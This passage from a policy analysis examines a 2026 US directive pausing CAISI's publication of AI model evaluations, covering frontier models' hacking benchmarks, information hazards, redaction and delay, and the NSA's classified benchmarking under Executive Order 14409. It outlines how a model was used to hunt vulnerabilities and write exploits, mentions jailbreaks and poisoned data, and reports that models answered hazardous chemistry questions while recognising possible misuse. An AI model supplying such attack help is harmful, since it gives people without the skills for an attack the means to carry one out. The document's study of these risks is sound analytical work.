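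The directive reduced this benefit less than the others, since CAISI kept publishing guidance on methods in the autumn. CAISI's sharing of its methods was already incomplete before June. Its May report promised a fuller description of PortBench and a longer account of its statistical method. Neither has a recognisable entry in NIST's list of publications, although the July report has an appendix on the statistics. CAISI has a good reason to keep some tests private, because developers could train on PortBench's tasks if it published them. Outsiders can still use the scores from such a test and a description of how it works.

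#### Checking developers' claims

The V4 Pro report found a six-month difference between DeepSeek's account of its model and CAISI's. The July report checked Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2 in the same way. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The report also included results on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, for which Z.ai had published none.

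CAISI has not published a comparable check of an American developer's claims since it took its present name. Its tables do include some scores for American models. The July report puts Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 57.2 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 40.7 percent on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known flaws. But CAISI did not compare these scores with what Anthropic and OpenAI had reported about their own products. The argument for publication as a check on companies is strongest for American models, because CAISI has the best access to them, but for those models it therefore rests mainly on what CAISI could have published.

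### Could others fill the gap?

#### Company reports

Developers know their models best and can test them before anyone else. But they also choose what to test and report, so a company may publish honest scores that still leave a misleading impression. DeepSeek's selection of favourable benchmarks shows how much that choice can matter.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by testers they select. This overstates the case, because government institutes in the United States and Britain also test models, but it is close to accurate for an American reader who cannot see CAISI's results on American models.

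Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies, so developers would no longer pick their own examiners. Companies could choose whether to join, and those that did would pay fees. Garcia and Siegel Singh also warn that recent Supreme Court decisions and growing partisan influence are eroding the neutrality of federal agencies. Their warning is a reason for caution about CAISI too, because if officials can stop its reports, they can also decide which ones appear, and readers may come to doubt those that do.

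#### Private evaluators

Private testers are often faster than CAISI. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and on 25 June Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described security evaluations by the companies Graphistry and Semgrep. CAISI published its assessment on 17 July.

The private tests were narrower. Semgrep, which sells software security tools, tested whether models could find a common flaw that lets one user open another's records by changing an identifier. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Two setups of Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming agent, scored 37 and 28 percent. Semgrep's own system, which used a workflow built for the task, scored 53 to 61 percent. In Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of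 59 challenges.

Axios reported that GLM-5.2's abilities as an agent rivalled those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at about half the cost. CAISI found it weaker than both at hacking. GLM-5.2 solved 39 percent of CAISI's hacking challenges, against 48 percent for Opus 4.8 and 71 percent for GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench it scored 21 percent, while the two American models scored about 40 percent.

These findings don't necessarily conflict, since a model can be good at spotting one kind of flaw and poor at building an attack. They show the value of a broader test. CAISI also ran the American models with the developers' outer filters switched off. A private tester with an ordinary subscription can't do that, although a developer could give a trusted private firm the same access.

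#### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute is the closest substitute for CAISI and has published more on American models. It released cyber evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

The UK's AI Security Institute also covers Chinese models. In its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking, it found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. CAISI had reached the same conclusion. The agreement makes both results more credible, but it also means the public would have lost little on this point if CAISI had not published its finding.

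The AI Security Institute publishes often and on many subjects. Over three days in July 2026, it released work on cheating in evaluations, on the monitors companies use to supervise their models, and, jointly with CAISI, on Kimi K3. In its trends report, which combines results from many models to show how abilities change over time, the institute reported that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40 percent of the time, up from less than 5 percent in late 2023. CAISI could combine results for American models in a similar way, which would show the public how fast models are improving and reveal less about any one company's product.

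The June directive did not bind the UK institute, but the institute depends on American companies for access to models. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI under memoranda the companies signed with the British government, and has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that provides for joint publications. The companies could limit that access if the US government objected to what the institute published. There is no evidence that this has happened.

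### What only a US government body could supply

Readers could have gotten most of the technical content in CAISI's public reports elsewhere. But several things would be missing if only companies, private firms and the British government published on AI models.

American agencies decide which models they will buy and which they regard as dangerous, and a British report does not reveal what those agencies know or believe. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to help evaluate models during procurement. Agencies can get those results internally, but school districts, hospitals and small businesses can't, and they would benefit from seeing them.

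CAISI can also draw on government specialists through the TRAINS Taskforce. It could publish a short conclusion from their work, such as that a model gave no useful help with a weapon, without publishing the test questions. A private tester would not have the same knowledge. CAISI has less of an advantage over the UK institute, because the British government has its own experts.

Developers may give CAISI less access to American models if they expect embarrassing results to appear under the government's name, a risk that reports on Chinese models do not carry. The joint tests of 2024 show that companies will accept some publication, but that evidence is limited to two reports on models that were about to be released anyway. CAISI might have to publish results late or in combined form to keep the access that makes its tests useful.

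## Whether published findings help attackers

The most direct security argument for the June directive is that CAISI's findings could help the people the government is trying to stop. No official is known to have made the argument in full. Set out step by step, it would run like this:

1. Some AI models can now give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.
2. Government tests reveal these abilities more fully than public tests do.
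3. Publishing the results would help adversaries.
4. That harm would outweigh the benefit of publishing.
5. Nothing short of a halt would prevent the harm.

Journalists have attributed only the claim about dangerous abilities to officials. Amrith Ramkumar, whose *Journal* article had linked the directive to concern about misuse, described a similar fear in a PBS interview on 16 June, Sy and Hudgins's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. He said administration officials worried that users could get around the safeguards of another Anthropic model, Fable 5, and get help with cyberattacks or bioweapons. Axios had earlier reported that national security officials feared a major AI-enabled cyberattack, while economic and technology officials worried about complicating the use of AI.

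The other four premises are a reconstruction of what an official would have to believe to reason from that fear to a halt in publishing. The premise about government tests fits what NIST has said about its access to models. But no known report quotes an official saying that CAISI's findings would help an attacker, or that the administration had considered and rejected milder measures.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

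Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to hack. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attributed its hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. They tested whether it could find vulnerabilities and whether it could write exploits, the code or inputs that take advantage of a vulnerability.

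The search procedure was simple. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a short instruction to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, the researchers had the model rank every file by how likely it was to contain a flaw, then assigned separate copies to different files. Another copy checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

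Anthropic's researchers found thousands of serious vulnerabilities this way, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Human experts reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of them.

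The improvement in writing exploits was larger. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a system remotely, left it running overnight, and had a complete working exploit in the morning. That is probably the most worrying result for a government, because it suggests that people who lack the skills for an attack could get them from a model.

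Anthropic therefore restricted access to Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It wanted to give defenders a head start before other developers produced similar models.

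When Anthropic wanted to give another 70 organisations access, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts that the company had enough computing power, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### Outside tests of Mythos Preview

Outside tests matter because Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as exceptionally powerful. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview hacking challenges, including expert-level ones that no model could solve before April 2025. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of the expert tasks. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that the institute later used for Kimi K3. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average,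 compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better, completing the same attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

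Academic researchers have tested exploit-writing in more detail. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, the set of 41 known browser flaws that CAISI also used for Kimi K3. Mythos Preview gained full control of the targeted software in 21 cases. No other model did so in any case with the standard setup. On a second benchmark, ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, but the makers of ExploitBench checked the results and transcripts.

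The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. There was no comparably difficult benchmark for finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations were 262 percent above their 2025 level in May, but companies were also spending far more to find them. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier models may have been nearly as good at finding flaws.

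### Model abilities in December 2026

By the end of 2026, other models had surpassed Mythos Preview's April results. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

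Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer of the two models succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, this was a large advance in eight months.

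Criminals are using AI too, though mostly for simpler attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The agency blamed the spread of automated hacking tools, along with cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones.

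There is less public evidence on biological weapons. Ramkumar told PBS that the latest models were capable of cyberattacks, but only that they "could be capable" of biological weapons. The closest recent measurement involving CAISI is DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test that Scale AI developed in partnership with the agency and published in October. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. These results show that the models readily provide relevant knowledge, but not that a beginner could make a weapon with their help.

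So the premise about dangerous abilities is well supported for hacking and more uncertain for biology.

### What government tests add

CAISI can learn more than an ordinary customer because it gets models with reduced safeguards and help from other agencies' weapons specialists. It can also run the same test on rival companies' unreleased models. But its tests are not always more revealing than the developer's own, because the developer also has the unfiltered model, usually for longer. Anthropic's researchers had been studying Mythos Preview for weeks when they published their findings. The government's advantage is probably greatest in biological and nuclear work, where its specialists know things that company staff do not. In hacking, much of the relevant expertise is in the private sector.

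### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the kinds he distinguished matter here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. An attention hazard arises when someone increases the danger by pointing out which part of already available information is useful.

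Almost any finding about a dangerous ability is an information hazard in this broad sense, so the label alone does not settle whether to publish. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that the answer depends on whether attackers would have learned the information anyway, whether they can use it, whether defenders can find a remedy, and how easily that remedy spreads.

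For software flaws, these conditions often favour publication. A browser maker, for example, can write a patch within days and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume the same of their own field, since some misuse has no easy remedy. There is no comparable way to protect a population from a new toxin.

### One report in four parts

Suppose CAISI tested an unreleased American model with roughly the hacking skills of Mythos Preview. Its full report might have four parts that differ greatly in how useful they are to attackers and defenders.

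| Part of the report | What it would contain | Gain for an attacker | Gain for a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | The model exploited 21 of 41 known browser flaws | Small | Moderate |
| Task list | Which 41 flaws, and which ones the model exploited | Small for old flaws | Moderate |
| General method | The instructions, tools and checks that testers used | Moderate | Large |
| Specific unpatched flaw | The location of a new flaw and an exploit for it | Very large | Very large for the software's maker, small for others |

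A criminal can do little with the score, because the model is not available. A foreign intelligence service might learn which company's model is most worth stealing, which is an attention hazard. But any competent service could already tell from Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos Preview was valuable. Defenders can use a score to justify spending on security. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC used the Zero Energy result similarly, to urge organisations to reassess their resilience.

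The task list gives an attacker little help if every flaw on it is old and patched. It might show that the model handles browsers better than industrial equipment, but browser makers would benefit from knowing that too. A list of biology test questions is riskier because it could show which steps in making a weapon government specialists consider hardest, which an attacker could not easily find out elsewhere. CAISI already kept its biology questions out of its July report.

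It is harder to judge whether publishing a test method helps attackers. Anthropic published its own search procedure, and an attacker can follow it as easily as the software's maintainers can. There is some evidence that attackers borrow from testers, since the hacking tools used in the autumn's attacks in Britain included software designed for red-teaming. The NCSC said the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities but made attacks faster and cheaper. Ready-made software is therefore riskier to publish than a description of how a test works. The administration seems comfortable with descriptions, since NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on testing methods, opened for public comment in November.

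Details of an unpatched flaw are a clear data hazard. An attacker who has the flaw's location and a working exploit needs little skill and may not need the model at all. Only the people who can fix the flaw need those details immediately. In April, Anthropic researchers reported that Mythos Preview had found a memory flaw in software that cloud companies use to keep customers' programs apart. They did not name the product because its makers had not yet fixed the flaw.

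A working jailbreak for an American model belongs in the same category. Budd (2026) argued for publication but warned that state actors could use malicious prompts or poisoned data to disrupt American infrastructure. CAISI should tell the developer about a jailbreak before telling anyone else, and perhaps never publish the exact prompt, because developers cannot always fix a model as completely as ordinary software.

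The case that publication helps attackers is therefore strong for unpatched flaws and jailbreaks, plausible for ready-made attack tools and some biology questions, and weak for overall scores. CAISI's public reports, including those on DeepSeek, had consisted mainly of scores and descriptions of methods, so most of the danger lies in material that CAISI was not publishing.

### Developers already publish similar findings

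If Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government publish the same kind of information, stopping CAISI from publishing it protects very little. On 9 June, the day the *Journal* reported the directive, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with a report on both models, the *System Card* (2026). As Epoch AI noted, the *System Card* described Mythos 5 as the company's most capable model so far on cyber tasks, well ahead of Opus 4.8 at skills such as writing exploits.

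Anthropic has continued to publish results since then, including those on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox test in its report on Mythos 5.1. In May, Cheng and colleagues called for more high-quality public benchmarks, arguing that the consequences of misjudging what models can do become more serious as the models improve. They evidently did not think scores were dangerous enough to keep secret.

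Officials could reply that results from tests with reduced safeguards are more sensitive. They show what someone could do after breaking the model's safeguards or stealing it, and so how much effort a theft might be worth. An adversary might also trust a US government finding more than a company's, since companies have an interest in making their models sound powerful. Many people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating how powerful Mythos was.

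This reply has some force, but the UK institute's practice weakens it. The institute published its Zero Energy results on American models tested with their cyber safeguards disabled, and disclosed that they were disabled. In July, CAISI published hacking scores for American models as comparisons for Chinese ones. The credibility of a government finding also helps defenders at least as much as attackers. A hospital director who dismisses a company's warning as marketing may take an official one seriously, while an attacker can often test a released model directly.

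The reply is strongest for details that only the government has. If a weapons scientist at a national laboratory found that a model had solved a particular problem in making a pathogen, no developer would be publishing an equivalent finding, and releasing it could help an attacker choose a model and a method. That is a good reason to keep the details of some evaluations secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold a browser-exploit score when the developer has released one from the same benchmark.

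Whether the harm outweighs the benefit also depends on how well defenders can respond. Defenders may be at a disadvantage for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Organisations that do not know what models can do are unlikely to catch up quickly, which weakens the case for withholding findings until they do. The British government has responded to the same imbalance by publishing warnings. For scores and general findings, the benefit of publishing probably outweighs the harm.

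### Redaction, delay and summaries

Even if some findings are dangerous, halting publication is justified only if milder measures would fail. Janet Egan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thinks openness and security are compatible. Security researchers' practices considerably support her view.

Researchers who find a software flaw usually report it privately to the maker and wait a fixed period before publishing the details. The delay gives the maker time to repair the flaw and protect users, and the deadline discourages it from ignoring the problem. Carlini and colleagues explained that under Anthropic's rules, the details come out no later than 135 days after the report to the maker. In April, makers had fully fixed fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found, so the researchers could discuss only a small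 fraction of them.

Anthropic also published a cryptographic hash for some of the flaws and exploits it kept secret. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a document, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from it. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the company had the same text when it published the hash. CAISI could do this with a full evaluation, publishing a summary and a hash now and the details when they are safe to release.

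Delaying publication has limits, though. Attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch, and Mythos Preview was good at turning known flaws into exploits before most users had installed the fix. Publication is therefore safe only once most users are protected, which may be well after the patch comes out. Organisations also have a large number of updates to test and install. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month in the autumn, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

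Delaying general findings about a model is less useful because there may be no single fix to wait for. CAISI could wait until the developer releases the model, as its predecessor did in 2024, and outsiders could then test the released version. A longer delay would make the report much less useful. In February the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would almost double if CAISI held back a report for Anthropic's maximum of 135 days.

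Redaction suits these findings better. DualChem shows how it can work even in a sensitive field. Scale described the subjects, the number of questions and the models' general accuracy, but withheld the test data. Scale said it did this to keep models from learning the answers, but it also keeps the questions from attackers. Publishing only combined results for several models, or a one-sentence conclusion, would reveal even less.

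Officials might answer that redaction depends on someone judging correctly what is dangerous, and that nobody can take back a mistake. Details that are harmless separately can also help attackers when combined. CAISI is small, and in June the government had not yet worked out how the new Executive Order would operate. Budd noted that under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides when it is appropriate to share the results of the new secret benchmarks with developers and researchers. A short pause while officials wrote rules for publication would have been a reasonable precaution.

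That justifies a pause of weeks or perhaps a few months, but not an open-ended one. It also fits poorly with CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2, which covered the model's hacking ability but left out the sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so its developer cannot stop users from removing its safeguards. If scores alone helped attackers choose their tools, this report would be more useful to them than one on an American model that its developer still controlled. If officials approved the report, they had accepted within six weeks that redaction could be enough.

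## Testing in a classified process under Executive Order 14409

Officials may also have stopped CAISI's reports because the government was moving model testing into a classified process under Executive Order 14409. They reportedly tied the pause to that order. On this argument, CAISI could not keep publishing results on abilities that the NSA was about to measure in secret. Its reports would have to end altogether or wait until the agencies had agreed on what to protect. The argument depends on what the order requires and what the government may lawfully classify, not on whether any particular report was dangerous.

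### Who runs the process

Section 3 of the order covers frontier models and puts three departments in charge: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), acting through the NSA's director; and Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up classified tests and a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult NIST's director and others, but did not need anyone's agreement.

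NIST has even less of a role in deciding which models count as dangerous, according to the text in the Federal Register:

| Official | Setting up the tests and framework | Deciding which models are covered |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury Secretary | In charge | No stated role |
| NSA director | In charge | Makes the decision |
| CISA director | In charge | Adviser |
| National Cyber Director | Adviser | Adviser |
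| President's science and technology adviser | Adviser | Adviser |
| NIST director, under the Commerce Secretary | Adviser | No stated role |

Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) described NIST as one of the agencies the NSA would consult on individual models, but the order does not name NIST among them. *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described the whole Commerce Department's role in the classified testing process as merely consultative. The order never mentions CAISI, which can take part only through NIST's director or under a general phrase about coordinating with other agencies.

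### The secret benchmark

Under section 3(a), the agencies must "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. They must also set the threshold of hacking ability above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The rest of section 3 applies only to those models. The order doesn't specify the test tasks or give a number for the threshold.

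The agencies are to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, but which determination is unclear. The usual reading is that the director decides which models are covered. Senator Budd took it to mean that the director also decides when to share results. If he is right, the NSA controls what leaves the classified process, but not CAISI's own tests, which are done outside it.

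Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) explained that the NSA can assess a model at this stage whether or not its developer cooperates, and may not tell the developer the result. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that companies could neither see nor contest the benchmark. "You can decline the program," he wrote. "You can't decline the label." A company also could not sue under the order, because section 5 states that the order creates no enforceable rights.

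In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the NSA director's double role in setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. The article proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. This would make the secret tests more reliable without publishing them, but the public would still have to trust the result.

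In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on the agency's efforts, which the article's summary compared to "a secret regulatory regime".

### Early access and the ban on licensing

Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development will count as covered. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". These organisations get the model early so they can use it to protect critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose them together, and the order has no criteria for the choice.

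Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, which may happen weeks or months before public release. The order sets no waiting period between the two releases. News reports often described the 30 days as coming before public release.

Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure, which are the closest section 3 comes to restricting publication. These requirements protect a company that shares an unreleased product. If CAISI tested a model under the framework, the requirements could well prevent it from publishing what it learned, at least until release. They do not apply to a model that anyone can download.

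Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the clause a disclaimer against the expected objection that the framework was disguised licensing. But Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". Senator Bernie Sanders had the opposite complaint, that a voluntary order did almost nothing to protect Americans.

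### An imagined model and a real one

Suppose a company has a new model, Model X. It wants to give it to a group of banks and power companies on 15 October 2026 and to the public on 1 December. If the company cooperates fully, events might go like this:

- **1 September.** The company tells the government about Model X and asks whether it will count as covered.
- **2 to 13 September.** The NSA runs its classified tests. It needs to use the model for this, but the order provides for access only to models that are already covered, so the company has to agree to earlier access.
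- **14 September.** The NSA's director consults the other officials and designates Model X a covered frontier model. The company may learn how the model scored, but probably not which tasks it faced.
- **15 September.** The 30 days begin. Agencies study the model while the company and the government choose trusted partners.
- **15 October.** The banks and power companies receive Model X and start looking for flaws in their own systems.
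- **1 December.** The company releases the model to the public.

The order doesn't cover what happens if the agencies are still testing on 15 October, or if they think Model X is too dangerous to release. The Brennan Center concluded that the company could apparently release the model anyway, but would know that it risked legal and financial consequences.

CAISI has no assigned role in this timeline. It could still test Model X under its own agreement with the company. On 1 December, when anyone can use the model, CAISI could publish a summary of its tests without breaching the order, as long as it left out classified material and the company's secrets. Its predecessor did something similar with two American models in 2024.

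The actual release of GPT-5.6 went differently. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, cited the episode as evidence that the scheme was voluntary in name only. The Commerce Department had just restricted Anthropic's models, which gave OpenAI a reason to comply.

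The 12-day wait fell between release to partners and release to the public, a period in which the order gives the government no role, and before the agencies had finished the framework. The text of the order is therefore an imperfect guide to what officials did that summer. They may have wanted CAISI to stop publishing for reasons related to the order but not stated in it. For example, a critical CAISI report during those 12 days would have complicated the decision on GPT-5.6, which would have been a reason to delay the report until after the launch.

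### The draft that Trump refused to sign

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May with technology executives present, but he called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the whole draft of the order Trump signed on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences between the draft and the signed order, both in section 3. The period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, after some in the industry had pushed for 14. The draft also had the agencies consult NIST's director directly, while the signed order has them consult the Commerce Secretary "through" that director. Both versions contain the same sentence banning mandatory licensing, although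 Defense One presented the ban as a feature of the new version.

The objections came mainly from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks. All three spoke to Trump between the evening of 20 May and the next morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that develop advanced models. Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March (Fortune, 2026) but still had influence with him. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that any federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might later become mandatory.

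The industry was divided. Semafor reported that OpenAI supported the order, and that the order's opponents succeeded by appealing to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office who wanted AI to advance quickly. Another, more trivial explanation is that several chief executives could not attend and would have sent less senior colleagues, according to Politico.

The shorter period won over Sacks, who called it a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war", since Trump had signed practically the same document.

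None of these reported objections was about secrecy. The classified benchmark, the NSA's power to designate models and the clause on sharing assessments are identical in the two versions. The plan for secret testing therefore existed by 21 May, at least 19 days before the *Journal*'s report. It probably came from the officials who drafted the order, since the companies were lobbying about other things. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* (2026) quotes a former federal official who gave one reason for the plan. The official said intelligence agencies had examined models with "a lot of hand holding" from the companies and relied on their explanations, but the government now felt ready to take a model and test it by itself.

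A technology industry source asked Axios whether giving the US government a model for 90 days would stop a company from sharing it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the question was still open in October. If the answer is yes, the order could also delay the British institute's reports.

### What counts as classified information

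Classified information is government information that an authorised official has formally decided to protect because disclosing it could damage national security. Obama (2009), in *Classified National Security Information*, set out the rules in Executive Order 13526. An official may classify information only if it meets four conditions:

1. The official has "original classification authority", meaning the power to classify information in the first place.
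2. The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
3. The information belongs to one of eight categories. They include intelligence methods, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security, and weapons of mass destruction.
4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

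Information is classified as "Confidential" if its disclosure could cause damage, "Secret" if the damage could be serious, and "Top Secret" if it could be exceptionally grave. An official with significant doubt about whether information needs protection must leave it unclassified.

The order also bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person or agency, or to restrain competition. They may not use classification to delay the release of information that doesn't need protection, either.

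These rules were still in force in the summer of 2026. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), published that August by ISOO, the office that oversees the classification system, cited Executive Order 13526 as their source. It also showed that they are hard to enforce, since the panel that hears final appeals had more than 1,200 cases waiting, over half of them because agencies had missed their deadlines. An official who classified a report to avoid embarrassment would be breaking the rules, but an outsider could need years to get the decision reversed.

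Agencies also withhold information that isn't classified, for several different reasons:

| Kind of information | What it is | Example from model testing |
|---|---|---|
| Classified | Government information that meets the four conditions | A test built on a software flaw that American spies use |
| Sensitive but unclassified | Information that agencies must handle carefully under other laws or policies | Weak points in a hospital's network |
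| Proprietary | A company's trade secrets and confidential business information | The design of an unreleased model |
| Export-controlled | Technology that a company may not send to certain countries or foreigners without a licence | A model that the Commerce Department has restricted |

The same information can be classified, a trade secret, or subject to export controls, or more than one of these, but the rules for each differ. A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, even if the secrets have nothing to do with national security. The company can agree to the publication of its trade secrets, but it cannot consent to the release of classified information. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and publishing a model's test score does not give anyone the model.

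CAISI's results meet the condition about government information, since federal employees produce them. Many would also fit one of the eight categories. The condition about damage is more difficult. An official could easily describe the harm from publishing an unpatched flaw or a step towards a biological weapon, but would find it much harder to do so for a benchmark score. A company's score from its own tests would normally not qualify, because the government neither produced nor controls it.

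Under the classification rules, when only a small part of a report is classified, officials must, whenever practicable, move that part to a separate addendum or prepare a version that they can release more widely. If officials had followed those rules, the natural result would have been a CAISI report with a secret appendix.

### Why the government might keep its tests secret

Public test questions can leak into training data, which could raise a model's score above the threshold. Suppose a model can solve 40 percent of a set of 100 hacking tasks without having seen them before. If it has memorised solutions to 20 of them, it will solve those 20 and about 32 of the other 80, for a score of about 52. With a threshold of 50, the NSA would label the model as covered because of the memorised solutions.

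Keeping the questions private solves this problem and doesn't require classifying them. The risk of leaks also doesn't justify withholding scores. CAISI withheld the tasks in PortBench but still published scores, and Scale AI did the same with DualChem.

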